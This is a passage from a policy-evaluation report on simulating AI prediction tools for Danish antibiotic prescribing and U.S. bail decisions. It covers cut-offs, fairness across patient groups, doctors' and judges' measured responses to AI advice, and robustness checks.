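The 8.1 percent reduction covers only prescriptions at the first visit. The rule treats 1,820 infected patients earlier and delays treatment for another 1,820. Among those it treats earlier, 71.8 percent eventually received an antibiotic under the status quo. If the same share of the delayed patients got one later, the later prescriptions the rule adds would cancel out those it avoids. In the worst case, where all the delayed patients got one, the total reduction would fall to 5.3 percent, which is still worthwhile.

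In 2017 the Danish government set a target of cutting antibiotic prescribing by a third within three years. The rule would achieve about a quarter of that reduction for the consultations in the study, all of which included a laboratory test. Ribers and Ullrich looked for signs that untested patients would differ. Among patients who received an antibiotic for a urinary infection without a laboratory test, 15.2 percent had a predicted risk below the lower cut-off, compared with 17.7 percent of infected patients in the study. The rule performed similarly at clinics that tested often and clinics that rarely did. These results are mildly reassuring, but they can't show how many untested patients were infected.

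### Who gains and loses among patients

The number of treated infections in each group can change substantially even when the total stays constant. The second column shows how the number of infected patients treated at the first visit changed under the common cut-offs. The last two columns show the overall results when each group has its own cut-offs, chosen to keep its number of treated infections constant.

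| Patients divided by | Change in treated infections, common cut-offs | Fall in prescribing, separate cut-offs | Fall in overprescribing, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 48: −19.9%; 48 or over: +15.2% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| Sex | Men: −33.1%; women: +5.0% | 7.9% | 19.9% |
| Immigration status | Immigrants: −33.7%; others: +4.4% | 7.0% | 17.7% |
| Income | Lower: +1.2%; higher: −1.1% | 8.1% | 20.5% |

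Men lose so much because only 24 percent of the men tested had an infection, so most men's predicted risk falls below the lower cut-off. Under the rule, they wait for treatment whatever the doctor found. About 495 infected men whom doctors treated at once would have to wait, while about 495 more infected women would get immediate treatment.

Preventing these shifts reduces the saving only slightly in most cases. Over two years, separate cut-offs for men and women save about 40 fewer prescriptions than shared cut-offs. Separate cut-offs by immigration status save about 210 fewer, and separate cut-offs by age about 380 fewer. The reduction for age is a quarter of the total saving, so a ministry that considers the shifts unfair can prevent them and keep most of the benefit.

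Separate cut-offs create a different inequality, much as they did for bail. Immigrants would automatically get a prescription once their predicted risk reached 0.459, and other patients once it reached 0.627. If two patients each had a risk of 0.50, the immigrant would get an antibiotic, while a doctor would decide whether to prescribe one for the other. The adjustment also protects only one kind of group at a time, so cut-offs that protect men as a whole might still delay treatment for many young immigrant men. It also preserves existing inequalities. Doctors immediately treated 62 percent of infected women but only 55 percent of infected men.

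### Four policies compared

The model of doctors' choices lets evaluators compare rules with policies that leave doctors in charge. Ribers and Ullrich simulated four policies on the 36,972 consultations at the 175 larger clinics. Their threshold rule differs from the pure one because the prediction takes the doctor's own decision into account. *Assessing the Value of Data for Prediction Policies* (Huang, Ribers and Ullrich, 2022) had used the same approach.

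A rule of this kind works almost like delegation. The invented doctor from earlier could divide 30 patients at 40 percent risk into a group of 13, of whom 10 were infected, and a group of 17, of whom 2 were. If the doctor prescribes only to the 13, the revised risk is 77 percent for them and 12 percent for the others. The cut-off in the simulation was 0.510, so the rule would follow this doctor's decision for all 30. When the predicted risk is very low or very high, the doctor's decision seldom moves a patient across the cut-off, and the rule overrides it. In practice, every doctor would have to enter a provisional decision at every visit, which is more work than the delegation rule requires.

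The policies had the following effects compared with the status quo.

| Policy | Prescriptions | Treated infections | Overprescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule using doctors' decisions | −8.9% | 0 | −22.7% |
| Prediction alone | +3.5% | +8.3% | −3.9% |
| Prediction with incentives | −8.1% | 0 | −20.6% |
| Incentives alone | −8.1% | −5.7% | −11.8% |

The simulation of prediction alone sets the noise in the doctor's use of the record to zero and leaves the examination and the preference weight unchanged. Adding incentives also raises every clinic's preference weight by 0.038, from an average of 0.43 to about 0.47, which is just enough to return the number of treated infections to its original level. With incentives alone, raising the weight by 0.021 is enough to cut prescribing by the same 8.1 percent.

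These increases look small, but a ministry cannot use the model to work out how large a tax or how forceful a campaign it would need to produce them. The model also assumes that a campaign would affect doctors who already worry about resistance as much as those who do not.

Incentives alone reduce both prescribing and the number of infections treated at every clinic. Doctors who cannot tell which of their borderline patients are infected become more reluctant to prescribe to all of them. Across the 175 clinics, about 43 percent of the eliminated prescriptions would have gone to infected patients. Combining prediction with incentives reduces prescriptions by the same amount, but the reduction comes from patients without an infection.

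#### Why information alone raises prescribing

A hypothetical doctor has the average Danish examination noise, 1.28, and a preference weight of 0.43, and does not use patients' records. Half of the doctor's 100 patients have a 20 percent risk of infection and half have a 57 percent risk. Without the prediction, the doctor starts from the average risk, 38.5 percent, for every patient.

| | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
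|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions to the 50 patients at 20% risk | 16 | 3 |
| Prescriptions to the 50 patients at 57% risk | 22 | 38 |
| All prescriptions | 38 | 41 |
| Infected patients treated | 22 | 26 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 16 | 15 |

With the prediction, the doctor drops 13 of the 16 prescriptions in the low-risk group and adds 16 among the 28 high-risk patients who had gone without one. The additions outnumber the cuts even though the doctor's risk cut-off for prescribing antibiotics is unchanged, because the prediction identifies more untreated patients above that cut-off than treated patients below it.

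All three totals move in the same direction as in the Danish simulation. They move further because the invented doctor ignored the records completely and had only two kinds of patient. The direction depends on the doctor's starting estimates. If these were well above the cut-off for most patients, a prediction would mainly identify people who could safely wait, and prescribing could fall.

#### How firm the results are

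The bootstrap confidence intervals are narrow, at 3.1 to 4.0 percent for the rise in prescribing under prediction alone and 7.9 to 8.7 percent for the rise in treated infections. They reflect sampling error but not the possibility that the model of doctors' choices is wrong. The effect of prediction alone depends on that model's estimates of skill and preferences, and it changed sign between the November 2020 version of Ribers and Ullrich's study and the later one. The effect of a threshold rule that holds treated infections constant is estimated from only the predictions and the doctors' recorded decisions. It was similar in both versions, a reduction in prescribing of 10.0 percent in the first and 8.9 percent in the second. A ministry can therefore put more trust in the size of the threshold rule's effect than in that of prediction alone, provided that doctors follow the rule.

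Ribers and Ullrich also repeated the 2023 analysis with patients who had gone 12 weeks, instead of four, without an antibiotic or a laboratory test. Prediction alone then raised prescribing by 4.1 percent and treated infections by 7.0 percent, but overprescribing fell by only 0.2 percent. At the 68 clinics with at least 200 consultations, the results were close to those of the main analysis. The increase in treated infections is thus much more robust than the small fall in overprescribing.

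### Scoring the four policies

The percentages in the table are relative to different totals. Doctors at the 175 clinics wrote 14,359 prescriptions, 8,704 for infected patients and 5,655 for others. An 8.3 percent rise in treated infections is therefore about 722 more people treated, and a 3.9 percent fall in overprescribing is about 221 fewer prescriptions. The net increase is 502 prescriptions, allowing for rounding. Each policy's score is the additional infections treated minus β times the additional prescriptions, as derived earlier.

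| Policy | Change in treated infections | Change in prescriptions | Score if β = 0.3 | Score if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule using doctors' decisions | 0 | −1,284 | 385 | 770 |
| Prediction alone | +722 | +502 | 572 | 421 |
| Prediction with incentives | 0 | −1,165 | 349 | 699 |
| Incentives alone | −496 | −1,163 | −147 | 202 |

For prediction alone at a β of 0.3, the score is 722 − 0.3 × 502, or about 572. This is equivalent to treating 572 more infected patients immediately without writing any more prescriptions.

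The two columns differ only in β, the weight on resistance. When β is 0.3, prediction alone is the best of the four policies, and incentives alone do harm. When β is 0.6, the threshold rule is best and prediction alone ranks third.

The threshold rule overtakes prediction alone at a weight of about 0.40, and prediction with incentives overtakes prediction alone at about 0.43. The value of 0.43 given earlier for the change of best policy is therefore approximate. In the sample with a 12-week gap, the threshold rule moves ahead at about 0.35. These differences do not matter for a ministry with a weight of 0.2 or 0.6, but a ministry with a weight near 0.4 has no clearly best policy and might reasonably choose the one that is easiest to carry out.

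Prediction alone beats the status quo at any weight β between 0 and 1, even though it increases prescribing. It still scores about 220 at a β of 1, where each additional prescription counts as much as an untreated infection. Prediction with incentives also beats incentives alone at any weight in this range, because it avoids about as many prescriptions and treats 496 more infections. A campaign on its own improves on the status quo only above a weight of about 0.43. It may be cheaper than building a prediction tool, but to choose it, the ministry would have to be fairly sure that it cares more about resistance than the average doctor does.

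#### A different setting can change the winner

Each of these four policies is one version of a more general policy. Ribers and Ullrich set the threshold rule to keep the number of treated infections constant, which makes little sense for a ministry that gives little weight to resistance. In the larger sample, using other cut-offs for the delegation rule would result in 20 percent more treated infections and 17.9 percent more prescriptions. At a β of 0.3, that version scores about 26 per 1,000 consultations, compared with 15 for prediction alone in the smaller sample.

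The samples differ slightly, and the cut-offs come from the same data as the results, but the gap is large. The finding that doctors should keep full discretion when β is low therefore applies only among these four policies. A rule designed for a low weight could do better if doctors followed it, because it would be based on the ministry's weight instead of the doctors' own. An incentive could also encourage prescribing when society's weight is lower than the doctors'. Analysts should adjust each type of policy to the weight they are using before ranking them.

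The results also depend on how much data the prediction uses. Huang and colleagues found that basic facts such as age and sex improved predictions substantially, but detailed health records allowed larger reductions in prescribing. An agency that judged new data only by the gain in AUC might stop collecting data too soon.

### Gains and losses across clinics

These totals can hide large differences between clinics. Ribers and Ullrich rescored each policy using each clinic's own estimated weight. They expressed the gain as a share of the gap between the clinic's actual decisions and perfect ones, as in the earlier formula for W.

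| Policy | Average gain by clinics' own weights | Spread across clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule using doctors' decisions | 7.4% | A sizeable share of clinics lose |
| Prediction alone | 11.9% | Every clinic gains |
| Prediction with incentives | 11.4% | Every clinic gains, though generally less |
| Incentives alone | −0.1% | Gains and losses are balanced around zero |

Many clinics lose under the threshold rule because it applies the same cut-off, 0.510, to all of them. Suppose the rule withholds prescriptions from 10 patients, of whom 4 are infected. A clinic with a weight of 0.33 counts the 4 delayed treatments as a loss of 4 and the 10 avoided prescriptions as a gain of 3.3, so it is worse off. A clinic with a weight of 0.53 values the same 10 avoided prescriptions at 5.3, so it is better off. A clinic with a very high weight can also lose, when the rule adds prescriptions that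 the clinic's doctors think are unjustified.

Under the threshold rule, some clinics would prescribe far more than they do now, while others would leave many more infected patients waiting. The number of treated infections stays constant only across all clinics combined. Under prediction alone, changes vary much less between clinics because each doctor's preferences and examination stay the same.

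Every clinic gains from prediction alone, mostly because the simulation assumes that doctors use the prediction perfectly and pursue their own goals. Under those assumptions, better information should help them by their own standards. The size of the gain is still informative.

With incentives alone, prescribing falls by 8.1 percent across the 175 clinics, but the doctor's own score hardly changes. This is because a small increase in a doctor's weight changes decisions only for patients close to the doctor's cut-off, where prescribing and waiting are worth almost the same to the doctor. Those decisions can matter a good deal to a ministry with a different weight.

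Across all clinics, prediction with incentives performs nearly as well as the threshold rule. It avoids about 120 fewer prescriptions over two years, but no clinic is worse off when scored with its own weights. For a ministry with a high weight, the smaller reduction may be a minor sacrifice for a policy that doctors have less reason to oppose. But if the incentive were a tax, some doctors might still consider themselves worse off, because their scores would not include the money they paid.

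## Predicting how people will respond to the tool

The simulations in the previous section assumed that doctors would obey every rule and use every prediction without error. Real doctors may ignore a tool, misread it or follow only the advice they like.

If doctors follow only some of a tool's recommendations, its effect can even be reversed. The Danish delegation rule withheld 4,390 antibiotic prescriptions from low-risk patients and added 2,870 for high-risk ones, which reduced prescribing by 8.1 percent. Suppose doctors accepted all the added prescriptions but refused half of the instructions to withhold one, because they worried about missing an infection. The number of prescriptions would then rise by about 675, or 3.6 percent.

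Analysts can reduce this risk by measuring how people respond to a tool and using those measurements in the simulation. An experiment with fictional or past cases is enough for a first estimate and puts no patient or defendant at risk.

### The Danish experiment

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports such an experiment on urinary tract infections. In late 2025, 372 Danish primary care doctors, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, assessed six vignettes, each describing a fictional woman aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of an infection. The doctors estimated the probability that she had one and said whether they would prescribe. They then saw a test result and answered again.

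The researchers randomly told 193 doctors that the result came from a dipstick and 179 that it came from an AI tool, which used the patient's medical history and dipstick result. They also randomized whether each result was positive or negative. Both groups read that the test had a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 80 percent and a specificity (the share of uninfected patients who test negative) of 60 percent.

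Because the stated accuracy was the same, doctors who followed Bayes' rule would have changed their estimates equally in response to either test. A dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, while an AI result changed them by 7.6 points, or 41 percent, less. About 34 percent of doctors in the AI group barely used the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7 percent in the dipstick group.

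Some of this caution would be reasonable if the tool's accuracy came partly from facts already in the vignette, such as the patient's age. But the patients were all young women, so age could explain little, and this kind of overlap would hardly justify ignoring the tool.

The doctors who ignored the tool resembled the others in age, gender and prescribing habits, but their clinics relied more on telephone consultations and used the microscope less. Doctors whose written comments expressed distrust of the tool or complained that it was a black box were more likely to ignore it, while those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to use it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark rarely holds individual doctors responsible for medical injuries. Doctors in a country with more malpractice suits might respond differently.

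#### Negative results that count too little

A positive result from this test is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.80/0.40), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (0.20/0.60), so it should divide the odds by three. Negative results are therefore stronger evidence. To see whether doctors allowed for this, Huang and colleagues estimated:

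log(final odds) = a × log(starting odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Here a is the weight on the doctor's starting belief and b is the weight on the test result. Both equal 1 under Bayes' rule.

| | Starting belief, a | Positive result, b | Negative result, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipstick, all doctors | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| AI tool, all doctors | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| AI tool, only doctors who used it | 0.82 | 1.26 | 0.77 |

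Doctors correctly gave negative dipstick results more weight than positive ones. Medical training teaches them that a negative dipstick result helps rule out an infection. They had no such rule for the AI tool, and its positive and negative results shifted their log odds by almost the same amount, about 0.6. Even the doctors who used the tool gave too little weight to its negative results.

Giving a negative test result too little weight can change a prescription. For example, a doctor with a preference weight, β, of 0.43 prescribes an antibiotic when the probability of infection is above 43 percent. If a patient's risk is 65 percent before the test, the odds of infection are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. A negative result should divide the odds by three, to 0.62, which is a probability of 38 percent, so the doctor should wait. If the doctor treats the negative result as no more informative than a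 positive one, the odds only halve, to 0.93. The probability is then 48 percent, and the doctor prescribes the antibiotic.

The doctors' choices in the experiment fit this pattern. When they had first intended to prescribe, they withdrew the prescription in 40 percent of cases after a negative dipstick result. The rate was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result. After a positive result, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two tests.

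#### Counting the same evidence twice

In a second stage, the doctors assessed three more patients and saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. About half the doctors learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, so the separate reading added nothing, assuming the tool used it well. The others learned that the two results were independent, so they should have changed their beliefs more. The average change in belief differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two groups.

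Suppose a patient starts at 25 percent risk and the AI result is positive. The odds double from 0.33 to 0.67, which is a probability of 40 percent. A doctor with a weight of 0.43 waits. The doctor then sees the positive dipstick result that the tool has already taken into account. With a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, as for some doctors in the experiment, the dipstick appears to multiply the odds by another 1.4. The doctor now believes the risk is 48 percent, and prescribes.

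Huang and colleagues compared similar patients with and without the redundant positive dipstick and found that prescribing was almost twice as high with it, at about 17 percent compared with 8.5 percent. The comparison included only 130 decisions, all about patients with weak symptoms, so the size of the increase is uncertain. More than three quarters of the doctors still wanted to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30 percent thought they could interpret it better than the tool.

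A health service can avoid the problem by leaving the dipstick result out of the tool, so that the prediction uses only information the doctor is unlikely to know. The Danish model already does this, since its data end before the visit. The service could instead combine all the information into one result and hide the separate parts, but many doctors would object.

### Putting measured responses into a simulation

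When a policy leaves the decision to doctors, the simulation can hold each doctor's preference weight and examination skill fixed and change only how the doctor uses the prediction. Analysts first calculate what the doctor would believe without the tool. They then calculate how much the prediction should change the odds, given what the doctor already knows, and apply the measured weights.

The invented doctor from the previous section has a weight of 0.43, ignores patients' records and sees 50 patients at 20 percent risk and 50 at 57 percent. A tool that labels the two groups "low" and "high" has a sensitivity of 74 percent and a specificity of 65 percent, which is close enough to the test in the experiment to use the weights from that experiment. The table shows the average results for such doctors, with scores calculated from unrounded figures.

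| Response to the tool | Prescriptions | Infected treated | Uninfected treated | Score if β = 0.43 | Score if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 38 | 22 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone uses it perfectly | 41 | 26 | 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Everyone has the average AI weights | 46 | 28 | 18 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 34% ignore it, the rest have the users' weights | 45 | 27 | 18 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Same, but starting beliefs keep their full weight (a = 1) | 43 | 26 | 17 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

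The scores in the last column use a ministry's weight of 0.6, while the doctors still decide with their own weight of 0.43. The tool slightly reduces unnecessary prescriptions if doctors use it perfectly, but increases them with any of the measured responses. With those responses, the ministry would lose between a third and three quarters of the gain it expected.

The fourth row is more realistic than the third because it doesn't assume that every doctor responds to the tool in the average way. For the patient at 65 percent risk with a negative result, the average AI weights give a probability of 48 percent, so every simulated doctor prescribes. If a third of doctors ignore the tool and the rest have the users' weights, those who ignore it stay at 65 percent and prescribe, while the rest fall to 42 percent and wait.

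The last row allows for random errors in the doctors' starting beliefs, which they entered with a slider. Such errors would make the estimate of *a* too low. A low *a* pulls beliefs towards 50 percent, which for these doctors means more prescribing. Since nobody knows how much of the low estimate is due to error, it is better to report both rows than to choose one.

A rougher adjustment is possible for the full Danish simulation, in which prediction alone raised prescribing by 3.5 percent and treated infections by 8.3 percent. If 34 percent of doctors ignored the tool and the rest used it perfectly, the increases would be about 2.3 and 5.5 percent. This assumes that doctors who ignore the tool would have gained as much from it as the others, which is plausible because ignoring it was unrelated to prescribing habits. But the adjustment leaves out the weak response to negative results, so it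 probably understates the rise in prescribing among doctors who use the tool.

When simulating responses to a rule, analysts should vary compliance separately for each kind of instruction. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 British clinicians decided whether fictional hospital patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Many of their decisions were the same with and without the tool, and they could identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the tool changed their decisions, it made them less willing to switch. A simulation would not capture this effect if it applied the same compliance rate to advice to switch and advice not to switch.

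A useful report gives the results if doctors never follow the tool, if they follow it as often as they were measured to, and if they always follow it, and shows whether the best policy differs between these cases. If a threshold rule beats an advisory tool only when every doctor obeys the rule, the ministry needs to know how much disobedience would make the advisory tool the better choice.

### Radiologists with an accurate assistant

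The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how an accurate prediction can make some decisions worse. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without probabilities from an AI system. The system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate still. But seeing the system's predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, because it helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the system was uncertain.

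The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own assessment. The tool did harm because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent evidence, when both they and the system had looked at the same image. The low weight cannot explain the harm, because giving good evidence too little weight only makes a tool less useful.

Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a patient's scan and puts the risk at 15 percent, while the AI reports 30 percent because of the same shadow. The AI's figure looks like new evidence of disease because it is higher than the usual 10 percent, and under the estimated weights the radiologist would raise their own estimate to about 24 percent. If the radiologist had already interpreted the shadow correctly, the increase is a mistake.

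Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct the errors, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist. They judged diagnoses against the combined opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. Other ways of constructing this standard produced similar results.

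*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a precise probability. Participants again gave the AI too little weight relative to their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate. The problem is therefore not limited to people who struggle with percentages.

#### Predicting several designs from one experiment

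*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to predict how people would perform with several versions of a tool without testing each one. Let x be the probability shown to a person, and V(x) the share of cases that people then decide correctly. Once analysts have measured V(x), they can predict a version's accuracy by averaging V(x) over the probabilities it would show. For cases that the version decides automatically, they use the AI's accuracy instead.

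For example, if people are right 80 percent of the time when they see a prediction of 90 percent, letting the AI decide would be more accurate. If they are right 70 percent of the time when they see 60 percent, the decision should stay with them. For prescribing, the comparison would use the average payoff instead of the share of correct decisions.

The researchers measured V(x) in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true, then used it to predict the accuracy of five designs. In a second experiment, all five predictions were correct to within 1.6 percentage points. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people its predictions for the rest. Hiding those predictions made almost no difference. This supports using a delegation rule without also building a system to advise doctors on the cases left to them.

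The method assumes that people respond only to the stated probability, not to the wording or how the designer grouped the cases. It may fail when people and the AI rely on much of the same information. In the fact-checking task, their assessments were only weakly correlated, at 0.13 to 0.20. A health service should therefore test the method's prediction for at least one design before relying on it for X-rays or patient records.

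People's reasons for ignoring AI predictions can also differ between settings. The fact-checkers gave the AI about the right amount of credit but were overconfident in their own information, whereas the Danish doctors who ignored the tool often said they distrusted it. Publishing the tool's accuracy might convince a distrustful doctor, but would do less to persuade an overconfident one.

Responses in hospitals vary just as much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The rejection rate fell from 30 to 12 percent by the second year, so a response measured at launch may not last. Greater agreement with the tool does not prove that diagnoses improved, and patient mortality did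 not change.

### Judges who receive a score

Court tools often include a recommendation as well as a prediction, and the recommendation can have its own effect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that lets us separate the two effects. Judges there already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The way risk was calculated did not change.

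Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no recommendation. Release without money bail became 10 to 15 percentage points more common, an increase of around 50 percent. The effect was similar for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. A simulation that treated the tool only as a source of information would have predicted no change, because the judges had access to the same risk levels as before. A simulation that assumed full compliance would have predicted an increase of more than 60 percentage points.

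Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to the legislature's advice if a released defendant committed a violent crime. In the terms used for doctors, the recommendation would have changed the judge's preference weight. Alternatively, judges may have felt bound to respect a new law, or they may have inferred from it that "moderate" meant a lower risk than they had thought. Which explanation is right matters to a court that buys a tool from a company, because a company's recommendation lacks the authority of a law and does not give judges the same political cover.

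Compliance also varied between places. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation, so the gap in lenient bail widened between Black and white defendants with the same risk score. A simulation with one compliance rate for the whole state would have missed this effect. Analysts who expect such differences should estimate compliance by court and recalculate the results for each group.

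#### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Angelova and colleagues examined what happens when judges in a large American city overrule an algorithm. Much as in the New York bail study, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate and used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

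The judges who did better overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendant. They were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's ability to pay, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little.

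The weaker judges became more likely to jail low-risk people after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright points out that it could also reflect fear of blame. Better predictions might reduce overreaction but would do little about fear of blame. Only about six of the 62 judges in the sample were in the successful group, so its distinguishing features are better treated as clues than as a way to select good judges.

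A simulation therefore needs an assumption about which cases people override, as well as how often they do it. Suppose Danish doctors refuse half of the delegation rule's 4,390 instructions to wait. If they choose these cases at random, 41 percent of the roughly 2,200 patients they treat will have an infection. At a β of 0.43, these overrides barely change the score. If 60 percent of the patients they choose are infected, the same number of overrides improves the score by about 370. Analysts should simulate both cases, unless they have data on how well people choose when to overrule the tool.

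Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of algorithms in criminal courts, summarises the results. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures from the advice, but Black offenders received longer sentences. In a simulation where judges always followed the advice, imprisonment fell and reoffending rose slightly, though the reoffending estimate relies on imputation. In practice, the score's influence on sentences declined over time.

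The review finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions overall, and the one randomised trial of a pretrial score found no significant effect on judges' errors. A court should therefore be sceptical of a forecast that assumes large changes in judges' behaviour, especially if they have no reason to follow the advice.

### Scores shaded to steer decisions

When a ministry knows that doctors will respond imperfectly to predictions, it may want to adjust the predictions to get the decisions it prefers. In 2020, the economists Cowgill and Stevenson called this "algorithmic social engineering" and warned that changing a prediction to reflect a policy preference removes information from it and can lead people to ignore it.

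Suppose a ministry wants doctors with a preference weight of 0.43 to behave as if their weight were 0.47. It could secretly multiply the odds behind every displayed risk by 0.85. A true risk of 47 percent would then be shown as 43 percent, and a doctor who trusted the tool would be undecided about prescribing. On paper, this would have much the same result as the policy that combined predictions with incentives, without the expense of a tax or campaign.

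A single doctor would probably not notice that the scores had been adjusted. Detecting a difference of four percentage points reliably would take around 600 patients with the same displayed risk, and the average Danish clinic in the study had only 211 consultations of any risk in two years. But anyone with national data could find the adjustment quickly. Doctors who learned its size could reverse it, while those who knew only that the scores were biased might stop using them. The ministry would then lose both the benefit of the accurate prediction and the reduction in prescribing it had hoped for.

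The danger to trust is hard to estimate from the Danish experiment because none of the doctors in it had discovered that a real score was biased. Doctors who used the AI tool and doctors who ignored it were about equally likely to agree that its designer had tried to influence their treatment decisions, which suggests that this suspicion was not a main reason for ignoring the tool.

Shading also hides a value judgement. A doctor who sees a lower risk may think that the patient is less ill, when the ministry has only decided to give more weight to resistance. It is more honest to show the actual risk and state the recommended cut-off separately. Kentucky did this by leaving the risk calculation unchanged and recommending lenient bail for scores below 14. Albright notes that a cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched the judges' existing rate of lenient bail, so the choice of 14 reflected a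 policy, which judges could reject while still using the scores.

Designers can allow for users' known mistakes without deceiving anyone. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off for a positive result so that sensitivity and specificity are equal. If the readings behind the Danish test follow normal distributions, both would be about 71 percent. A positive result would then multiply the odds of infection by 2.4 and a negative one would divide them by 2.4, so doctors who treat the two as equally informative would be right. However, the test would miss 29 percent of infections instead of 20 percent, and the simulation should include these extra missed infections.

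### When vignette results carry over to practice

The evidence that doctors' behaviour in the Danish vignettes resembles their real practice is encouraging but limited. Doctors in the top quarter for prescribing in the vignettes worked at clinics that also prescribed more to similar women than the clinics of doctors in the bottom quarter. The clinics of doctors in the two middle quarters did not differ clearly from those of the bottom quarter. This comparison supports using vignettes to measure how freely doctors prescribe, but it is much weaker evidence of how they will use an AI tool, because none of them had used this one with real patients.

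Results are most likely to carry over to a real tool that presents the same kind of information in the same way. For example, doctors' weak response to negative results is a good guide to how they will use a yes-or-no test with unequal sensitivity and specificity, but a poor one for a tool that displays a 32 percent risk, because they would not have to work out how strong the evidence is. The finding that doctors count overlapping results twice is safer to generalise, because radiologists made a similar mistake with probabilities and real images.

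The patients in the vignettes should also be similar to those the tool will be used for. The Danish vignettes left out men and older women, whose histories may contain more that a doctor does not know. Doctors might value a prediction more for these patients, or distrust it more because the cases are complicated. An evaluator could find out with little extra work by adding a few of them to the vignettes.

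Vignettes probably overstate how much attention doctors pay to a tool. In the Danish experiment, the result appeared on the screen and the doctor had to enter a new probability before continuing. During a busy clinic, a doctor may never open the tool. Even in an experiment, the British clinicians looked at the explanations for the AI's advice only 9 percent of the time when they were available. If the real tool requires an additional click, the simulation should assume that doctors use it less often than they did in the vignettes.

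In other respects, vignettes may make doctors seem more sceptical than they would be in practice. A doctor who sees laboratory results confirm a tool's predictions for months may come to trust it, though early errors could have the opposite effect. The Danish estimates therefore describe the first weeks of use better than later years.

Vignettes are least reliable when people care about who will be blamed. Voters may blame a judge if a defendant she released commits a violent crime, but she takes no such risk when the defendant is fictional. An experiment could therefore accurately measure how a risk score changes judges' beliefs and still miss the effect of a recommendation like Kentucky's. For such decisions, it is better to base the simulation on evidence from courts that have already changed their advice, if the new recommendation has similar authority.

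## Testing robustness and checking the forecast in a trial

A simulated gain depends on the analysts' choices and on past cases that may not resemble future ones. Before a health ministry or court acts on it, a reviewer should ask the analysts to vary their main choices one at a time and report how much the result changes. Most policies that pass these checks still need a trial to show how people respond to the tool.

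### Setting cut-offs in advance

Ribers and Ullrich chose the delegation rule's cut-offs after seeing the outcomes for 2011 and 2012. To see how much this mattered, they simulated the rule for 2012 with cut-offs from an earlier period. They tested yearly updating, which applied the best cut-offs for 2011 throughout 2012, and monthly updating, which applied each month's best cut-offs to the following month.

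| Cut-offs updated | Prescriptions, cut-offs chosen with hindsight | Prescriptions, cut-offs chosen in advance | Treated infections, cut-offs chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | −8.6% | −5.0% | +3.0% |
| Half-yearly | −8.7% | −7.9% | 0.0% |
| Quarterly | −8.8% | −8.7% | −0.4% |
| Monthly | −9.2% | −9.2% | −1.0% |

With yearly updating, the ministry would have achieved less than 60 percent of the reduction it expected. But the rule did not perform badly. It avoided about 530 prescriptions and treated about 190 more infections, while the hindsight cut-offs avoided about 910 prescriptions and treated no additional infections. For any preference weight, β, below about 0.5, the yearly cut-offs had the higher score.

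A change in calibration probably explains much of the miss. In the published monthly averages, predicted risks were slightly too low in 2011 and slightly too high in 2012, so using cut-offs that suited 2011 led to automatic prescriptions for too many patients a year later. Updating the cut-offs more often corrects this sooner, but each new pair is then based on fewer patients. Updating them every six or three months looks like a sensible compromise.

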